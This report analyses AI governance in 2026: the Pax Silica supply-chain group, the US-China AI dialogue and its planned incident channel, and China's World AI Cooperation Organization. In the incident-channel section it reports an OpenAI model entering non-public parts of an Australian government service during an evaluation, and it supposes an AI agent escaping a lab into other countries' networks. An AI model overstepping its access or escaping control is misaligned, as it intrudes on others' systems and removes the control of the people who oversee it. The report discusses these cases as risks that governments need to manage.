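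The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. It also wanted money from private investors and sovereign wealth funds. As of mid-November, public records did not show how much the government had appropriated or paid out, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). Tanner and colleagues trace the fund to money Congress provided under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law to support American chipmaking.

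The most developed project is a cargo system called Pax Pass, which would start in Panama. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof of a consignment's contents and origin. Software would check this against cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and AI would help estimate the risk. Low-risk cargo would clear faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest. Customs authorities would still make decisions under their own national law. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the pilot and its possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing showed estimated funding of $0. Applications closed in August, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner.

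Bean notes that Pax Pass's real-time tracking of shipments could help to enforce export controls on AI chips. The same records might one day help inspectors to check compliance with a wider agreement about who holds large numbers of chips. The project has no such purpose now, and governments outside the group would have to trust a system that the United States designed and paid for.

### Have common suppliers replaced common rules?

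The Quad's approach has changed since 2021, when its four governments issued principles and started mapping chip supply at the same summit. In 2026 the same four signed a declaration about protecting supply chains. The G7 has changed in a similar way. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, its leaders discussed supply-chain security, sharing information about incidents, and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, even though work on its reporting framework had continued in May. The leaders had not entirely abandoned common rules, since they made commitments on children's safety online.

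The best evidence for displacement comes from Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica and is in charge of it. He told the Financial Times that the group would "shape" an American alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, contains the commitment that led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's main AI forum. Helberg went further than Kratsios did in his 2025 speech to the UN, because Helberg named a rival project.

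Defenders of such groups reply that a supply-chain club and a rule-making forum do different jobs, so the club displaces nothing. Helberg has also made a version of this argument, telling the newspaper that no existing group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy". The argument has considerable merit. The UN Dialogue was not going to finance mineral refineries or speed up customs checks on chips. The members have also kept up their other work. The EU signed the declaration on 25 June, and less than two weeks later its representative at the Dialogue in Geneva stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Seven of the ten founding members of the institutes' network have signed the declaration, and the network finished its first guidance on testing that July. For those seven, the silence on testing may only mean that they do that work elsewhere.

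But the reply covers only Pax Silica's work on supply. The June statement also takes a position on how governments should regulate AI, a subject for the OECD and the UN Dialogue, and one of the five proposed working groups would continue that discussion among ten countries. Even some of the supply work overlaps with the WTO's. The declaration calls for coordination against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) but doesn't mention the WTO, which has had rules on dumping for decades. In the roadmap they agreed in 2022, the United States and the EU had promised to follow WTO principles on technical standards.

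Whether Pax Silica substitutes for a wider forum therefore depends on the signatory. For the United States it partly does, at least on regulation. Washington has not left the UN process, but it took part only at working level in Geneva, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The declaration commits its signatories to so little that the United States and the EU can evidently sign it for nearly opposite reasons. According to Brussels Report, Helberg argues that "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to invest in duplicate capacity, while the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

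Pax Silica also probably did not cause the decline in talk of rules. Kratsios had rejected central governance at the UN three months before the launch, and the Quad's last leaders' summit was more than a year before it. More likely, the second Trump administration preferred supply deals and its partners accepted that focus. If so, a later administration could return to common rules without first undoing Pax Silica.

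The group could still undercut wider forums through access to models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models since the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. In the declaration, the signatories say only that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. If Washington made membership a condition of access, members would have a reason not to support any UN rule that Washington disliked. So far this has not happened, and none of the three texts contains such a bargain.

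### What outsiders say

China has objected most strongly. The day after ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised "closed and exclusive" circles and divisions based on ideology, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. It predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a market.

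The State Department had answered this charge at the launch by calling Pax Silica a "positive-sum" partnership that did not aim to isolate others, as Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported. That is hard to reconcile with the original declaration's passage on "countries or entities of concern". China's point about cost is stronger than its point about governance. Refineries and factories outside China would duplicate capacity that already exists, the same fault Helberg finds in digital sovereignty. The members may reasonably decide the extra cost is worth paying as insurance against a cut-off. China's complaint about governance applies more to the June statement on regulation than to the San Francisco text, which is mostly about protecting assets.

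Some gaps in membership are harder to explain by rivalry with China. Canada attended the first summit as a guest, but neither it nor Mexico was among the signatories that summer. Bean lists their absence as a common criticism of the initiative, along with its lack of focus and binding force. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in June through a separate statement.

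There is also opposition in countries that work with the group. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Protesters also gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. People who live near a hub have a more immediate stake in the agreement than most of the governments that signed it, but the published texts give them no say.

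Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting where experts worried that Pax Silica and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization would together push governments towards two blocs. Several also pointed out that Pax Silica has no public framework or roadmap. Naím, who defended small groups, argued that they should stay open to any country willing to play by their rules, but Pax Silica has published no rules for joining.

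## The United States and China: AI talks from 2024 to 2026

The United States held talks with China about the dangers of AI while recruiting partners for AI supply chains that depend less on China. The two governments have published no joint text on the subject. After each meeting, each publishes its own account of what they agreed, and the accounts differ often enough that a reader needs both.

### Geneva, May 2024

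Officials from the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to one near San Francisco. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on the chips used to train models. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments announced no joint statement, project or set of rules.

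The two sides had also sent different kinds of people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch". Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania ran China's side of the talks and seemed to treat AI as another subject that could steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had. The Americans treated the talks as a specialised exchange about security risks. They would have learned little from diplomats about how Chinese developers test their models, and because they had come to discuss safety, they were unlikely to offer anything on chips.

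The choice of delegates can't be the whole explanation, though. China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, which deal with AI at home, also took part, and the two governments would have disagreed over chips whoever went to Geneva. Both said they wanted to continue talking, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

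Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in November 2024 in Lima, at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. The White House said the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's readout included the same point. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed it. The American readout also mentioned that the two governments had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, a rare reference to multilateral texts in this series of talks.

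The statement names a specific restraint, which the Geneva meeting had not produced. But it falls short of a substantive commitment, because nobody outside a country's nuclear forces can check who or what takes part in a decision to launch. It also covers only the decision to launch. Software could still sort satellite images, warn of an incoming missile or recommend a target, and a president with a few minutes to respond might do little more than approve its recommendation.

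As far as outsiders know, neither leader gave anything up by making the promise, since neither government had said it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. The promise still gave later negotiators a statement that both governments had published, which is rare in these talks.

Trump's return to office did not bring the broader dialogue that many people had expected. Washington was lukewarm about it, according to Geopolitechs, and most of the bargaining over AI concerned chip exports and computing power. Academics and former officials kept meeting unofficially. At the thirteenth round of one such series, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked through scenarios for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control", as CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)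 records. (CISS is a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

By the time Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, American models had given both governments a more concrete reason to talk. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the summit, predicted that Chinese models would soon match them and argued that a model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, regardless of which country built it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

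The participants described the result differently. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors", such as criminal groups, from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi and that there "could be" an agreement. He said it was hard to put up guardrails while competing, but then added that he did want some. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had not formally announced such an agreement by then.

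Bessent's protocol and Guo's dialogue are compatible, but the protocol would require more than holding talks. To work against criminals, it would have to deal with open models, many of which come from Chinese companies. Neither government can take back a model's weights once a company has released them. Brookings lists open-source models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two sides still have to settle.

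Bessent also said he thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. That may well be part of the reason, but it is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement, since on this reasoning China's interest would fade as it caught up.

### Trade negotiators take over

After the summit, trade negotiators took over the AI talks. CGAIG, an AI governance research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, said this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel, whereas the Geneva talks had run through diplomats and scientific contacts. It expected the AI talks to lean towards export controls and model governance as a result. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington.

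China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and the first official one under Trump, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

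The arrangement helps the AI talks because they no longer need their own place in two crowded calendars, but it also exposes them to disputes over tariffs. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over a trade dispute unrelated to model testing, and it would presumably be at least as willing to suspend talks with China. A treasury and a commerce ministry may also struggle with technical questions, since neither tests models.

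### The texts of September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its list of results late on the 25th, and China followed on the 26th. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American text. The Chinese version below combines Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) with the foreign ministry's name for the talks, taken from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

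| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning line | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two sides' accounts closely match in substance. Both announced a dialogue and a channel, and both called the coming session the "next" one, which makes sense if the September trade round counts as the first. That much agreement is an achievement, given how the Geneva talks went.

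The most visible difference is in the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China went on writing "artificial intelligence". The new phrase appears to be the Trump administration's name for the whole field, since on 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" altogether (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). But researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a literal reader could think that the American text covers only future machines, while the Chinese text also covers today's chatbots. The two governments want to warn each other about "SI incidents" and "AI-related incidents", so they should state in writing that these are the same thing.

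The dates differ slightly too. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

Neither text describes the channel any further. Berkowitz pointed out at once that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. At the same summit, the two sides also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system in a warship's defences malfunctioned, officers would then have to know which of the two lines to use.

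### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Before the next meeting, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Testing before release would have been new for these talks, since the September texts do not mention it. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary listed neither pre-release testing nor human judgment.

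Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. China published its account of the meeting the same day (杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). Bessent gave his account to CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

| | Bessent's account | Chinese account |
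|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |
| Military use | AI should not act on its own in major military actions | Not mentioned |
| Whose view it was | Both presidents' | Xi's |
| What follows | He described no next step on AI | An action plan for the whole relationship, with no AI item named |

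The Chinese account presents the sentence on human control as Xi's remark about what the two countries should do, not as a point they agreed on. It reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so the two presidents use different names for the technology even within this one document. It contains nothing about military decisions.

Bessent's wording shifted as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human involved. The first rule would cover a missile-defence system that has seconds to react, and both countries would find it hard to accept. The last would let a human approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to software.

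China may have privately agreed to something it chose not to publish, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military promise. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Beijing published the nuclear sentence in 2024, so it doesn't routinely omit such agreements, and an official returning from a summit has an incentive to describe its results favorably. Until China confirms the military understanding, it rests on one American official's report. The nuclear statement remains the only limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

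### Did the November session take place?

There is no public evidence that the promised round of talks took place, although it was the only promise from September with a deadline. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may regard their talks around the summit as the promised round, or they may have met privately. But without a date, a list of participants or a readout, outsiders have nothing to hold either side to.

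The channel is no further along, judging by the governments' public statements. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the two countries as still "establishing" it. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert. Neither government has announced a test of the channel or its use for a real warning.

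Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects their tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be the main business left for that meeting. In September they extended the truce by only two months. If the truce lapses, the AI dialogue will lose the trade consultations where it has so far been held.

### How an incident channel would work

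Some officials and reporters compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A phone line between leaders doesn't suit most AI incidents, because they begin as puzzling entries in a computer log.

A recent case shows what the channel might be for. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. They could not have known that no American official had ordered it, and some of their superiors would have assumed that one had. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side will mistake a technical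 accident for an attack. In LaRoche's view, the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

A warning that an AI model has escaped would have to pass through several people, any of whom could decide to wait. The developer would notice the escape and tell its own government. If officials there judged the case serious enough, they would tell the other government when it started, which addresses the traffic comes from, whether it is still going on, and how to block it. The receiving government would pass this to the people who run the affected systems and reply with what they see. Both governments would stay in contact until the model had stopped.

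The weakest step is the developer's report to its own government, because a government can't pass on information it doesn't have. The reporting duty that a White House task force announced in October should help in the United States. China would need a similar duty for its own companies.

The published texts do not specify who would make the calls. For most incidents, the natural choice would be technically trained duty officers who are available day and night and can call in ministers if the matter grows. Bessent has led the talks, but the treasury does not investigate runaway software. The American agencies that could, such as CAISI or the cyber director's office, have had no announced role in the channel. China would likewise have to choose among its foreign ministry, its internet regulator and its security services.

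The two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report over the hotline. A low threshold would overload it with trivial faults, and a high one would leave it unused until a disaster. One option is to sort incidents into tiers, with routine cases going into a periodic exchange and only the worst prompting an immediate call. The unofficial group in Dubai had already begun work on risk tiers and the meaning of "loss of control", which officials could build on. Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of CGAIG, argues that cooperation should rest on reciprocity, including mutual exchange on how to report safety incidents and evaluate models, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A reciprocal rule would at least protect each side from being the only one to disclose its incidents.

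Bessent has spoken only of "prompt" or swift notice, without giving a deadline. As a rough guide from domestic law, California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If an AI agent were moving through another country's networks, notice would have to come within hours at most. The country giving notice would often have to call before it understood what had happened, and the country receiving it would have to accept that the first message might be wrong.

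Even on a well-designed line, a warning reveals that a developer has lost control of a system and roughly what the system can do, and it may point to an unrepaired security flaw. A government might therefore prefer to stay silent. It might also lie, and describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident once the other side had found it. The receiver would therefore check every message, which takes time that the two governments may not have.

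A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Washington wanted to calm things down, but Beijing saw no reason to talk to a government that had just fired a missile. Calls about AI incidents may be more likely to be answered, because the caller will usually be the side admitting a problem. Regular test messages would take almost no effort and would show whether people answer, and the two governments could announce the tests without revealing anything secret.

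### A technical exchange or negotiated limits

People who favour the dialogue disagree about what it should aim for. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hold back even that. Bessent's agenda of best practices and warnings is similarly limited, as is his idea of keeping models away from non-state actors, which would not require either government to restrain itself.

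The alternative is to negotiate limits on what the two countries build or use. A reporter raised this contrast with the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September, saying that China had long favoured a comprehensive approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the United States preferred a limited one that concentrated on safety and on alerts between particular parties. The reporter said the new channel looked closer to American thinking and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo Jiakun replied that China had always taken a constructive part in global AI governance, but did not say whether its position was changing, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

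A good argument for going beyond an exchange is that a warning line comes into use only after something has failed, and does nothing to slow two rivals who are each cutting corners to stay ahead. Cai describes the result as a paradox in which both sides may become less secure as each tries harder to find security in a technological lead, unless they share some guardrails. Trump argued the opposite in May, saying that guardrails and competition do not go together well. ChinaTechNews reports that in September he again said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

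Much of this disagreement depends on whether either side could check that the other was keeping to a limit. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but from outside, a training run looks like any other work in a data centre, and neither country is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon. Without checks, a limit would mostly constrain the side that intended to comply. Negotiators might agree on checks for the few computing sites large enough to train a frontier model, because those sites are hard to hide, but this would require far more trust than the two countries have shown so far.

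The narrow approach is also more sensitive than it sounds, because attackers can use red-team results as instructions. American and Chinese testers could work together without revealing secrets by using an open model, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in their pilot on Llama. This would also create a group of people on each side who have worked together and use the same terms for the same faults, which the channel lacks.

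Starting small has a drawback if it becomes a reason to stop there. But the two governments have not yet shown that they can hold an announced meeting on time, so they would be unwise to begin with the hardest subject.

### Chips for safety promises

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials complained about chip controls, and the trade negotiators who now handle AI also deal with export controls. This overlap could lead to a bargain in which Washington loosens the controls and Beijing promises to take AI safety seriously. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and the controls as another issue to settle.

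The objection is that the exchange would be unequal. The chips would be useful to China from the day they arrived, and the United States could not recall them if China broke its word. China's safety promise would be easy to make and mostly impossible to check. The chips would also add to the AI capability that makes the promise necessary.

Those willing to negotiate over the controls answer that China has little reason to offer more than talk if Washington rules out the one thing China has asked for. A more careful bargain could offer rented computing power, which is reversible because a provider can cut off a customer's access, unlike chips already shipped to China. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

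The chips may also be worth less as an inducement than either side of this argument assumes. In the months before the Beijing summit, the United States eased some of its controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on the most advanced chips, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The Commerce Department had licensed some H200 sales by the time of the summit, but reportedly none of the chips had reached China because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" and thought that China was trying to build up its own chip industry. China will not give up much for more access to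 chips that it keeps its own companies from buying. It would presumably care more about the best chips, but the Trump administration has shown no sign of offering those.

There is no public evidence that either country has traded concessions on chips for commitments on AI safety. The greater danger is that the two issues will interfere with each other, for example when one department tightens chip controls in the same week that another hopes to agree on a warning line.

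### At the UN and the military AI summits

In 2024 the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The United States sponsored a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, so the support was easy to give, but it shows that the two rivals could work through the UN in the same months that they were making no progress in Geneva.

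The United States and China were less willing to support international texts on military AI than on civilian AI. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it and China did not vote for it. A year earlier, their presidents had agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Spain hosted a summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. Neither the United States nor China signed, although both had endorsed the call to action at the first of these summits in 2023.

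The United States and China accepted a principle between themselves and then withheld their support from wider texts on much the same subject, which comes closer to substitution than anything in the agreements between the United States and its allies. The UN resolution was broader than the Lima statement, however. It covered whole systems of command and communication, including early-warning software, which the Lima statement does not cover, so a government could sincerely support the statement and still object to the resolution. A nuclear power may also dislike having non-nuclear states write rules for its arsenal. But if Bessent's report from Shenzhen is right, the two presidents agreed privately in November to a principle much like the ones their governments had declined to sign in Spain nine months before.

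China rejects the idea that the bilateral channel replaces other forums for governing civilian AI. When the reporter asked on 28 September whether it could serve as a framework for global governance, Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue as part of building a stable relationship (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Beijing has its own reasons for praising the UN, where many governments are friendly to it, and it recently founded an international AI organisation. Still, its position leaves room for both bilateral and global governance.

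On 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios had taken the same line at the UN 14 months earlier, but Trump said it during a bilateral negotiation about AI risks. This suggests that Washington sees direct talks with Beijing, rather than general rules, as the right way to handle those risks. The dialogue therefore serves the United States partly as a substitute for global rules, while China, at least officially, treats it as an addition to them.

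Another weakness of the channel is that it includes only two countries. Australia owned the server in the Medicare case, and it would have learned nothing from a line between Washington and Beijing. An agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory could reach any country with an internet connection, and most governments would have to rely on one of the two to warn them. American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on what counts as a serious incident. If they do, their definition would be worth publishing so that the UN's Global Dialogue or the G7, whose leaders in June discussed sharing information on incidents, could build on it.

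Trump and Xi also agreed to a wider declaration with Vladimir Putin on 19 November. It covers UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. The passage on nuclear risks was the obvious place to restate the Lima principle with Russia as a third party, which would have required nothing new of any government that already accepted it. The three governments could still take up the principle in the new nuclear dialogue, but the declaration does not require them to.

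## China's agreements with other countries and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In September 2026, just after Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. But China also signs AI agreements with individual governments, and in July 2026 it founded an AI organisation outside the UN with 28 other countries. The wording of these agreements fits the usual contrast, in which China favours the UN and the United States favours chosen partners, better than the practical work does.

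### The declaration with France

Xi and Macron issued a ten-point declaration on AI and global governance during Xi's state visit to France in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that they pledged effective measures against AI's potential and actual risks, but they did not list any. The declaration's topics include personal data, the rights of people whose works AI systems use, cyber capacity in developing countries, linguistic diversity and the future of work. One sentence of the Chinese text calls for respect for both sovereignty and fundamental rights, so it includes the phrase that mattered more to each president.

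The only promises an outsider could easily check were about attendance. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) reports that China was willing to take part in the AI summit France would host in 2025, and that it invited France to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. China attended the Paris summit and signed its final statement.

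The declaration by China and France is unusually specific about the UN. The two governments promised to build on UN work such as the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. They also agreed that countries must develop and use AI in line with the UN Charter. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who sat on the advisory body, helped draft the declaration, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. In this case, people and ideas moved from the UN into a bilateral agreement.

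When Macron visited China in December 2025, the two presidents cited the declaration again but made no new commitments on AI. The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) supports the authority of the UN and a trading system centred on the WTO, but does not mention the new AI organisation that China had proposed that summer.

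### Brazil, Laos and Russia

China's agreements with developing countries are more practical. On 5 July 2025 its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, signed a memorandum with Brazil's science ministry and presidential office to set up a joint centre for AI applications. According to Lingua Sinica, a research site that tracks such agreements, the centre aims to provide open-source services, form industrial partnerships, train talent and strengthen "AI development foundations", a vague term that could cover anything from data centres to textbooks.

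Guangxi, a Chinese region that borders Vietnam, signed the agreement with Laos that February. They agreed to build an AI innovation centre, the first such platform between China and a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Guangxi's officials planned similar centres in other ASEAN countries to help them develop AI models under their own control. The goals for the two centres, as quoted by Lingua Sinica, include no budget, number of trainees or deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as meeting them.

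Both centres have at most an indirect link to the UN. The one in Laos carries out a Chinese plan for AI capacity-building, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced two months after the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same subject. The centre also responds to a joint statement between China and ASEAN. The UN resolution may have given China a reason to do this work, but China designed the plan and picked the partner.

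Some of China's AI cooperation with Russia involves Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a developer of AI models. In January 2025, with sanctions restricting Russia's access to advanced computing hardware, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. A month later Sberbank announced plans for joint projects with Chinese researchers, according to Lingua Sinica.

The two governments are also parties to a declaration on AI by the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the declaration, which opens by citing the group's charter and naming the leaders of nine member states. The list doesn't include the leader of India, which is also a member.

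### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published at the same conference, calls AI an "international public good". Chinese officials presented WAICO as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

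The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that for almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, and eight more had joined by early August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 of the 37 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Ethiopia are among the larger members. Neither India nor any G7 country is on the list.

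WAICO is based on a treaty, unlike nearly all other AI agreements between pairs or small groups of governments. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, but he described the organisation as still in preparation. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so in November WAICO had founding members and a headquarters city but apparently did not yet legally exist.

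Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article (Magliveras, 2026). The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation's functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build capacity, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to work with other organisations and promote convergence with "the process within the U.N. framework". One of its purposes is to address AI risks "collectively", but none of its functions is to test models or warn members about incidents.

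Every member has a seat on WAICO's Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would be a quorum, and 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of that size. With only the minimum three members, two would be a quorum, and neither could outvote the other. Magliveras warns that WAICO could in that case amount to a bilateral arrangement, though presumably a temporary one.

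Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it does not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, subject to the Council's approval. That makes it multilateral in form, although Magliveras points out that one state devised it and has so far run the project. A government that wants to join can read the rules first, so WAICO also meets a condition that Naím set for small groups. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, has not met that condition.

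### How new is it?

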